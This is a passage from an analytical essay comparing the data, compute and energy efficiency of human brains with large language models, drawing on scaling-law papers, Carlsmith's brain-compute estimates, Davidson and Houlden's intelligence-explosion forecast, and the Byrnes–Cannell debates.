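Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* as 0.34 and *b* as 0.28, which gives a saving of 8.5. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in that fit, and their corrected values, about 0.35 and 0.37, give a saving of 7. So Patel is right about compute-optimal models. His claim that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is weaker, because if both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000.

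Many models aren't compute-optimal, though. The optimum is around 20 training tokens per parameter, but small models cost less to run, so developers often train them on far more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. Small size hurts such a model's performance much more than lack of data does, so enlarging it saves more data than enlarging a compute-optimal model would. Each row of the table uses the same amount of training computation.

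| Starting model | Saving from unlimited parameters, original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 8.5 | 7 |
| A third of the parameters, three times the tokens | 32 | 26 |
| A tenth of the parameters, ten times the tokens | 200 | 160 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 models illustrate the difference because the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected fit, an infinitely large network could match the smaller model with 166 times less text and the larger one with 11 times less. The original fit gives smaller savings, about 55 and 5 times, because it puts the optimum for models of this size at more tokens per parameter. Each model's training text is about 56,000 times the 200 million words that Patel's adult takes in. The corrected savings would reduce that ratio to about 340 for the small model and 5,000 for the large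 one. The small model's ratio falls further partly because its loss is easier to match.

The brain is also finite in size. Increasing a compute-optimal model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would reduce the data it needs about fourfold. The smaller model would have trained on about 100 trillion tokens, or 375,000 times the adult's words, and the larger one would still need more than 80,000 times the adult's words. According to this scaling law, size explains a good part of the gap for small models that developers trained for a very long time, but little of it for the largest models.

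### How far the law can be trusted

All these figures extrapolate the law well beyond the experiments behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues' networks had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, in a single pass through the data. The brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest network had parameters. An adult's 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, roughly a twentieth of the smallest dataset.

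The law's form also fails when text is scarce and networks read it repeatedly. Because the law simply adds its terms together, it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million will raise the loss equally in networks of every size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text. They found that the cut hurt large networks more, presumably because small ones couldn't make much use of the extra text anyway. A formula in which the two shortages interact fitted their results much better:

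$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{D^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

Here *D* counts only distinct tokens, α sets how fast the loss falls as the network grows, and ρ sets how sharply the scarcer resource dominates. Under this formula, a larger network helps less when text is the main bottleneck, as it is for the brain. Patel's tenfold saving may therefore be an overestimate.

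Neither formula applies to a brain unless a synapse does about as much as a parameter, and it may do more or less. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron took an artificial network with five to eight layers. Some people infer from this that the brain is equivalent to a far larger artificial network than its synapse count suggests. But nobody tested how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Byrnes also doubts that all this biological detail matters, and compares it to a calculator's transistors, which a laptop doesn't need to simulate in order to multiply.

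The brain also needs synapses for duplicate circuits. A convolutional network can use one edge detector across an entire image, whereas the visual cortex needs a separate copy for each part of the visual field. The higher estimates of how many parameters a synapse is worth would imply that GPT-3, with fewer than 0.2 trillion parameters, knows or does only about a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, which Branwen finds hard to believe.

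The LessWrong essay argues that size matters most in driving. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, so the driver's brain is over 3,000 times larger than the largest network that fits. According to the essay, a network this small needs vast amounts of data to compensate, and may never become reliable enough without better hardware. Waymo and Tesla could get around much of this limit by training a large network in a data centre on relatively little driving, then using it to train the small one. Using large networks to train small ones works well for language models.

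### Spending computation to save data

Kim and colleagues trained networks on only 200 million tokens, but with as much computation as the networks could use. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the data and extra parameters helped up to a point, after which the networks memorised their training text and got worse at predicting other text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Weight decay fixed this. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a network tends to keep only patterns that recur in the data. The best setting for large networks was about 30 times the usual one.

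Weight decay let the 1.4-billion-parameter network match the best ordinary recipe with 2.09 times less data. The loss now fell steadily with size, but the curve soon flattened:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} \quad (N \text{ in billions})$$

At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is already below 0.04. An infinitely large network would improve the saving only from 2.09 to 2.29.

This is fairly strong evidence that size alone doesn't explain the brain's efficiency. The network already had seven parameters for every distinct token. A brain has about 500,000 synapses for every word a person takes in by adulthood, but this curve predicts almost no benefit from raising the ratio that far. However, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to only four sizes of network, and the largest was 70,000 times smaller than a brain.

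Training several networks helped more than enlarging one. In ensembling, engineers train networks from different random starting points and average their predictions, which cancels some of their individual mistakes. Two networks with 300 million parameters each can do better than one with 600 million. Averaging five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the data requirement 3.75-fold, and Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would reduce it 5.17-fold.

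The arrangement of the parameters matters as well as their number. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has proposed that thousands of small columns in the cortex each learn their own model of an object and then combine their results by voting. This is still a theory, but if it is right, a large brain might need less data to learn, as an ensemble does.

An ensemble can also pass on most of its advantage to a small network. Kim and colleagues had eight networks jointly generate new text, then trained one network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this and the original text. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. A fresh network trained on text from a single network of the same size outperformed that network and matched the estimated limit for one infinitely large network. So on 200 million tokens, training on self-generated examples helped as much as unlimited size was estimated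 to.

Later work has increased the savings. In the Slowrun benchmark, researchers try to get the lowest loss they can from 100 million tokens, about as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard, with no limit on computation. Q Labs, which runs the benchmark, claims in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that an ensemble of ten networks, each with 1.8 billion parameters, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The size of this tenfold saving depends on how well the company tuned the standard model.

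Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, explain why some earlier recipes got worse when given more computation. Those recipes relied on an extended Chinchilla law by Justin Lovelace and colleagues, which includes a penalty for memorisation:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{(DR)^b} + P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{D^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

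*R* is the number of passes over *D* distinct tokens, and *P* and the Greek letters are other constants. The penalty grows with more passes or a larger network, so beyond about 10<sup>19</sup> operations on 100 million tokens, extra computation raised the loss. Baron and colleagues tuned weight decay and step size for each network and used spare computation to add networks to an ensemble. Their loss kept falling, from 3.27 at 10<sup>19</sup> operations to under 3.20 at 10<sup>20</sup>, while the older recipe never got below 3.35. The best size for each network levelled off, so they put most of the additional computation into enlarging the ensemble.

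Xu and colleagues also trained networks on both normal and partly hidden text, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Their work casts doubt on an apparent advantage of diffusion models, the kind that won a BabyLM prize in 2025. With the usual weight decay and 100 million tokens, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

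The table lists each method's savings relative to the same kind of network trained without it, so the savings can't be multiplied together.

| Method | Distinct tokens | Saving in data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one network of 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 2.1 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, one network of unlimited size | 200 million | 2.3 | Extrapolated |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 3.75 | Measured |
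| Unlimited networks of unlimited size | 200 million | 5.2 | Extrapolated |
| Partly hidden text added to strong weight decay | 200–400 million | 1.3 | Extrapolated |
| Ten networks of 1.8 billion parameters (Slowrun) | 100 million | 10 | Developer's claim |

These methods can take a lot of time as well as computation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment also affects how much it can learn from repeated text, and that the best setting can require an impractical number of sequential steps. *q0* (2026) builds an ensemble that uses less computation by collecting a varied population of networks during one long training run. It matches a strong ordinary ensemble with far fewer passes over the data.

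Another approach is to generate more training text. The LessWrong essay describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. They find pairs of similar documents in a corpus, train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then use it to write new documents for the whole corpus. The new documents keep the topic but may change the angle or genre. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters trained on both the original and new documents answered questions better than models trained repeatedly on the originals alone. The improvement was up to 60 per cent of that from training on 20 times as much real text. Because accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to data, this doesn't mean the method reduces the real text needed by a factor of twelve.

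Data savings may be larger for a model that has already had a lot of training. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With their predictions averaged, the copies scored 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from changing the standard settings, since using smaller batches of examples alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

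Even with Q Labs' tenfold improvement in data efficiency, a network trained on 100 million tokens only matches the loss of one trained on a billion. The circuits for learning from a prompt seem to require at least 2.5 billion tokens. Known ways of using more computation therefore narrow the gap, but they don't bring today's networks close to learning as people do from the amount of language a child hears.

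### Branwen's catapult

All these experiments used networks far smaller than a brain, and researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest loss soonest. Branwen suspects this is the wrong way to look for human-like learning. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he proposes that an enormous network, trained in large steps on a small and varied set of texts, would eventually stop memorising and learn the general rules behind its data.

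His main model for this is grokking, which researchers have seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. A network first memorises every sum in its training set and fails on all others. If training continues long enough, with weight decay discouraging memorisation, the network sometimes begins to solve sums it hasn't seen. It has replaced its memorised answers with a method, which takes less information to store.

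Branwen thinks ordinary training settles too quickly on a memorised solution. Large steps could "catapult" the network out of it, and smaller steps could then refine the new solution it reached. He expects spare parameters to help because they provide smooth routes between solutions. Repeating this cycle would produce bursts of error followed by progress, much as children go through phases. The finished network would store few facts but generalise much more widely. He also compares weight decay to Giulio Tononi's theory that synapses strengthen during the day and the brain scales them down during sleep.

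The full test would be a dense network with between 10 and 100 trillion parameters, deep rather than wide, trained on about 100 million carefully chosen words. Branwen suggests trying smaller versions first:

- **Arithmetic.** Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and look for a training schedule that makes performance on them improve faster with scale. They would then look inside the network to check that it had learned a real method.
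- **Pictures.** They would train small image networks in the same way, and test them on unusual photographs or on images altered slightly to fool them. Branwen says that few other theories predict that a small network could resist such tricks merely because of a strange training schedule.

He writes that there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising and lowering the step size in large ones. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun entrants come closest. He considers them consistent with his idea because more parameters, heavy regularisation (measures against memorisation, such as weight decay) and many passes over the data improved results. But their largest ensemble has only 18 billion parameters in total, and they don't test the catapult. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, loss fell smoothly with size and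 larger networks did best with smaller steps, though large networks often need smaller steps for unrelated reasons.

Memory is a bigger obstacle to a full test than arithmetic. One pass over 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, some 500 times fewer than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But with standard training software, the network would fill the memory of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Many passes would multiply the number of operations, and nobody knows how many passes it would take. This uncertainty also makes the proposal hard to refute, since its supporters could blame any failure on stopping too early, and Branwen expects early runs to look like failures. The small tests are more useful because researchers could afford to run them for a very long time.

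### Brains of different sizes

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex, which is close to what they expected for a primate brain of that size. Rodent brains scale differently. Their neurons get larger as the brain does, so a rodent would need a brain of roughly 35 kilograms to have as many. Several genes found only in humans, including *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, seem to increase the number of neurons, which fits the picture of a scaled-up primate brain. But *SRGAP2C*, also found only in humans, slows the maturing of synapses and makes them denser, so the human brain changed in more than size.

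Even if the human brain is just a larger version of a primate design, that design could still be much better than a transformer. If brains followed the Chinchilla law, it would be hard to explain why the growth was worthwhile. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and according to the law, enlarging a network from 33 to 100 trillion parameters reduces its loss by only about 0.003, however much data it has. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favored so much extra tissue for so small a gain. Either brains benefit more from size than transformers do, as Patel's separate curve would suggest, or the added neurons are useful for something other than reducing the data needed to learn, such as storing more knowledge.

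Brain size doesn't reliably predict learning ability within our species or between species. Branwen points out that a child can lose half the brain early in life and develop surprisingly well, and that brain volume has a modest effect on intelligence. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A honeybee has about a million neurons, yet it can learn which colour of flower contains nectar in a few visits. Bees evolved to learn about flowers, so this shows that an animal with the right prior can learn fast with few neurons.

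Ravens are harder to explain this way because they solve varied problems. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were much better at learning from others, but no better than chimpanzees at most tasks about space, quantity and cause. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues adapted the tests for eight hand-raised ravens, and by four months of age the birds scored about as well as the apes overall.

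A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, but the raven's neurons are more densely packed. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A raven has some 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the region that corresponds to the cortex. That is more than some monkeys have in their cortex, but perhaps a fifth of a chimpanzee's number. The evidence that ravens score about as well as chimpanzees on cognitive tests comes from only eight birds, and the scores don't measure how many examples an animal needed. Still, if the result holds up, the arrangement of neurons can make up for a severalfold difference in their number.

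## What do the brain's energy and computation budgets show?

The argument from the brain is about energy as well as data. A person learns on about 20 watts, while training a leading AI model takes a building full of chips. A learner's energy use depends on how many operations it performs and how much energy each one takes, but only the number of operations is evidence about how it learns.

### Three megawatt-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours

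A brain that runs at 20 watts for 18 years uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours, which would power an average American home for three or four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. The estimate starts from 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies the chip-hours by that wattage, then by 2.03 for other equipment such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three-quarters because chips rarely draw their full power. The number of chip-hours is based largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the total is quite uncertain.

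On these figures, training Grok 4 took about 100,000 times as much energy as a brain uses by adulthood. The ratio falls to about 20,000 if we count the whole body, at roughly 100 watts, which seems fair when the AI figure includes cooling. The rest of this section keeps to the brain alone. We can split the ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{energy}_{\text{AI}}}{\text{energy}_{\text{brain}}} = \frac{\text{operations}_{\text{AI}}}{\text{operations}_{\text{brain}}} \times \frac{\text{joules per operation}_{\text{AI}}}{\text{joules per operation}_{\text{brain}}}$$

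Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the 246 million hours come to about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* gives a figure of the same order for recent frontier models, around 10<sup>26</sup>.

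The figures for the brain are much less certain. Estimates of the computation needed to match a brain range from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, with 10<sup>15</sup> the usual middle figure.

| Assumed brain computation (FLOP a second) | Factor from number of operations | Factor from energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 62,000 | 1.6 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6,200 | 16 |
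| 10<sup>15</sup> | 620 | 160 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 6 | 16,000 |

In every row, the two factors multiply to 100,000, the brain's total energy advantage. If the brain does very little computation, nearly all of that advantage comes from needing fewer operations, and its learning procedure must be remarkably efficient. If it does a lot, nearly all of it comes from using less energy per operation.

### Why an operation costs more on a chip

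A chip spends much of its energy moving data. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that reading a 32-bit number from external memory took about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Moving data also limits speed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites the programmer Jacob Cannell's figures for graphics chips, which in about 2022 could perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second from memory. A program has to reuse each byte about a thousand times to keep the arithmetic units busy. A synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on a signal, so it doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory.

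Computing with less precise numbers also takes less energy. In Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers took about 15 times as much energy as multiplying two 8-bit ones. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that synapses in a rat's hippocampus are even less precise, with about 26 distinguishable sizes, or fewer than five bits.

The brain also saves energy by using lower voltages than a chip. The energy needed to charge a wire or a membrane rises with the square of the voltage. A nerve impulse is a swing of about 0.1 volts, while a chip's transistors run at around 0.7, so a chip would need some 50 times as much energy to charge the same capacitance. Chip designers can't simply lower the voltage to match, because transistors become slow and unreliable at very low voltages. Neurons can be slow because most of them fire only a few times a second or less.

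Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware is improving by roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, better chips would close a 160-fold gap in about 15 years without any change in how models learn.

The two factors aren't fully independent, though. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large tables of numbers in which nearly every entry matters. Few neurons in the cortex are active at any moment, and a learning method that worked this way would waste most of a graphics chip's capacity. Researchers therefore have a reason to prefer methods that suit the hardware, and they may have passed over others that need fewer operations.

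### Training once, using many times

A company trains a model once and then runs copies of it for everybody. Training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, or 3.1 kilowatt-hours for each of 100 million users, which a brain uses in less than a week. By the age of 18, the brains of 100 million people have together used about a thousand times as much energy as that training run.

Using the model also takes little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent developing it. A brain uses that much in under two minutes, so a person who takes longer than that to write the answer uses more energy than the chatbot. Coding agents use far more per task because they read and write much more and "think" for longer.

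The final training run uses only part of the computation needed to develop a model. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky shows figures, it accounted for less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Including this would raise Grok 4's total at least fourfold if xAI divided its computation in the same way. A similar count for people would have to include the computation done by their teachers, and perhaps by evolution.

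Sharing a model among millions of users makes AI cheaper per user but doesn't make the model a better learner. The argument from the brain should still compare one brain with one training run, particularly the number of operations each needs.

### How much does a brain compute?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

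The first method multiplies together what the brain's parts do:

$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{–}10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}} \times \underbrace{0.1\text{–}1}_{\text{spikes a second}} \times \underbrace{1\text{–}100}_{\text{FLOP per spike}} \approx 10^{13}\text{–}10^{17}\ \text{FLOP a second}$$

The second method starts with the computation machines need to do the job of one part of the nervous system, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does. The third method uses Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. If every operation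 erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can do in a second. Carlsmith only briefly discusses a fourth method, which is based on how much information neurons send one another.

He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These are estimates of what would suffice with the right software, which he warns might be very hard to create, rather than measurements of what the brain does. The most efficient program for a task might not resemble the brain at all. He also notes that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. His estimates leave out memory, which can be a tighter limit. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed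 to store its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

A brain learns while it runs, so these figures for running a brain also cover training it. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The gap between the computation for training and for running is larger in artificial networks. One of Carlsmith's examples is an image classifier that needs 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture and took a billion times as many to train. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes writes that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of a year of the engineer's work. For AI systems, one extrapolation gives a ratio of several hundred million, and he has no good explanation for the difference.

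The next table compares a lifetime of human learning with the training of some well-known models. The developers published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, but the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outsiders' estimates.

| Learner | FLOP used in training | Multiple of a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 30 years at 10<sup>15</sup> a second | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3 |
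| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 |
| Largest Llama 3.1 (2024) | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 350 |

Carlsmith's first method gives a range of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> for the lifetime figure. If the top of that range is right, Grok 4 used only a few times as much computation as a person does in a lifetime.

On the middle estimate of the brain's computation, the brain's advantage over Llama 3.1 is much smaller in compute efficiency than in sample efficiency. Llama trained on about 56,000 times as many words as Patel's adult takes in, but used only about 70 times as many operations as the adult's brain performs in 18 years. The brain therefore performs about 800 times as many operations per word as Llama did. Most of the brain's operations are for seeing and moving, so this ratio doesn't measure how hard people think about words.

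### The brain as a benchmark

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. They use the lifetime figure to estimate how much more capability such AI could get out of the same hardware before reaching a limit, and they place the brain partway to that limit.

They assume that training this AI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 10,000 times the computation in a human lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they estimate that its training would be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They call this a "very toy calculation", and it is the ratio of two guesses. The ratio would be the same whether people's advantage came from a better architecture, evolution or better experience.

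Next they estimate how far human learning itself falls short of the best possible, and they list seven possible improvements. The table's last column, which isn't theirs, gives the ingredient each improvement would change.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Saving | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | Size and data |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 | Data |
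| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Data |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Architecture and learning rule |
| Combining the best of what varies between people | 3 to 10 | Unclear |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 | Architecture, learning rule and prior |
| Direct exchange of internal signals between copies | 3 to 10 | None of the five |

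The low estimates multiply to about 10<sup>4</sup> and the high ones to 10<sup>14</sup>. Davidson and Houlden think the top figure is extreme and may count some gains twice, so they reduce it to 10<sup>10</sup>. Together, both steps put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond their imagined AI. Their model, based partly on this estimate, gives about a 60 per cent chance that AI doing its own research would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten.

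The largest item is their claim that the brain is "undertrained". They treat the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses as parameters and assume it takes in one data point a second, or about 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years. The Chinchilla law's optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter would require 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> data points, which would take more than 60 million years at that rate. Because human lives are far shorter, evolution may have produced a very large network that learns from very little data. If the law applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could perform as well with about 30,000 times (4.5 orders of magnitude) less computation, according to a calculation Tamay Besiroglu did for them.

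But with the corrected constants for the law, the same calculation gives the smaller network about 300 million parameters and about 7 billion training tokens. That is roughly the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. People are plainly more capable than GPT-2, so brains can't be following the Chinchilla law, and the 30,000-fold saving has little support. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different law, but they still find it very plausible that the brain is undertrained. Byrnes also sees some truth in the idea but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills often level off, which would be surprising if the brain needed millions of years more practice.

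Even if the brain is undertrained, correcting this would make its data efficiency worse, because the smaller network saves computation by training on seven times as many data points. Being undertrained describes the brain's advantage, which is that it learns from little data for its size. How it does so well with so little data, as when children learn language from relatively few words, remains an open question.

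Architecture clearly plays a role in only two of the seven items and may play a role in a third. Together those three come to a factor of about 30 to 30,000. They are improvements on the brain, so they can't explain why the brain is ahead of today's models. One of them, removing the brain's physical constraints, makes its lead more puzzling. The constraints Davidson and Houlden list are slow signals, the inability to use one set of connection strengths in several places, and synapses that can respond only to nearby information. Transformers trained with backpropagation already have none of these constraints. If that is worth a factor of 3 to 100, as they estimate, the brain must have another advantage large enough to make up for it and still leave the brain ahead.

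Davidson and Houlden admit to a fair amount of guesswork and call the distance to the limit especially uncertain. They note that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency, for reaching GPT-2's level of performance, was about two orders of magnitude in three years. That figure and their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude aren't quite comparable, because the first measures how efficiently developers can reach a fixed level of performance, while the second describes how much more capability they could get from a fixed budget. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical, and doubt that AI-driven software progress would last for more than one order of magnitude. There is also reason to doubt the gains from better teaching, because evolution has had a long time to tune how babies learn to see, move and understand other people. If much of the valuable learning happens in infancy, improving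 what people study at 20 would reduce the total learning required by only a small part.

### One gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a new kind of AI to need far less computation than any of this suggests. He guesses that roughly one consumer gaming card could run an AI as capable and fast as a person, and could also train it from random parameters. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so Byrnes's figure is about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. A high-end gaming card from 2022, running at full speed, would take about a year to do that much computation. Byrnes expects developers to spread the work over more hardware and finish in perhaps a couple of weeks.

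He defends the hardware figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He uses Carlsmith's multiplication but prefers low-end values for the number of synapses, how often they carry a spike and the work done per spike. This gives at most 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, close to the speed of the gaming card. He thinks even that is too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, for the reason he illustrated with the pocket calculator, though he says he gives no justification for this factor. His real example of such overhead is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a 3-gigahertz computer, while less exact programs had already run the same games at 25 megahertz.

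Memory is a bigger problem for Byrnes. He originally argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could hold and read through 100 times a second. He later raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his conclusion about the card, although it holds only 24 gigabytes. He added that a learner may need much more storage than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to track many possible explanations that turn out to be wrong. So even if one card could run a trained AI, it might be far too small to train one.

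Cannell objected that training would take about 1,000 such processors because of the memory required. He argued that if the brain's knowledge can be compressed, using it in that form would take more computation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and, by his estimate, needs about a tenth as many operations as the cortex for the same amount of thinking. But his figure for GPT-3 seems to leave out most of the computation needed to learn from each token. By the usual count of six operations per parameter, GPT-3's advantage is only about threefold. That still favours Byrnes, but it assumes that one token is equivalent to one human thought.

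A more general reason to doubt his guess is that the methods that have made networks learn from less data, such as EfficientZero V2's imagined practice and large ensembles, have mostly used more computation for each example. If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, the brain also uses a lot of computation per example. By the age of 12, a child's brain has performed about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Baron and colleagues used at most about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP on 100 million tokens, nearly 4,000 times less.

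So nobody has tested whether a familiar architecture would learn like a child if it used as much computation as a child's brain on as little text. The flattening curves in those experiments suggest that known methods would stop improving long before they reached that amount. But if Byrnes is right about training, a person's level of computation is only about 25 times what Baron and colleagues used, and the brain uses most of its operations to cope with slow, noisy parts. His disagreement with those who expect sample efficiency to require a lot of computation therefore depends on how much of the brain's activity is useful computation, which we can't determine by counting spikes.

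### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

If the brain were already close to the limits of physics, engineers could match its energy efficiency but not greatly exceed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows at its temperature, noting that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane after every impulse. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, called this a misunderstanding and argued that the brain is close to the best that conventional computing can do.

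At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, the brain uses 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules per operation, about 7 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Cannell points out that a synapse multiplies and adds graded signals, which takes far more energy than that minimum, and that the signals also have to travel between neurons. The gap therefore supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. If, for illustration, erasing a bit reliably takes 50 times Landauer's minimum and even a rough multiplication involves a thousand such erasures, the brain uses only about 130 times the minimum for that multiplication, before counting any energy for communication.

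The dispute is largely about which energy losses are unavoidable. Byrnes, who sides against Cannell here, gives the example of a long nerve fibre, which uses energy along its whole length to move one bit, although in principle moving a bit doesn't require erasing anything. Cannell replies that ordinary wires lose energy too. Reversible computers, which would avoid erasing bits, might escape the limit, but he excludes them because nobody has made them practical. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argued against Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, and Cannell partly rewrote his case in response, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

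Several readers of Cannell's first reply questioned whether the limit matters. One pointed out that birds fly further than jets on the same energy, but people who need to cross an ocean quickly still take a jet. A company can also build a bigger machine and pay for the power. If computers kept using 160 times as much energy per operation as a brain, running the equivalent of one brain would take 3.2 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about $2,800 a year, much less than an engineer's salary. Cannell accepts that energy won't be the main constraint on the first human-level AI, but expects it to make up a growing share of the cost.

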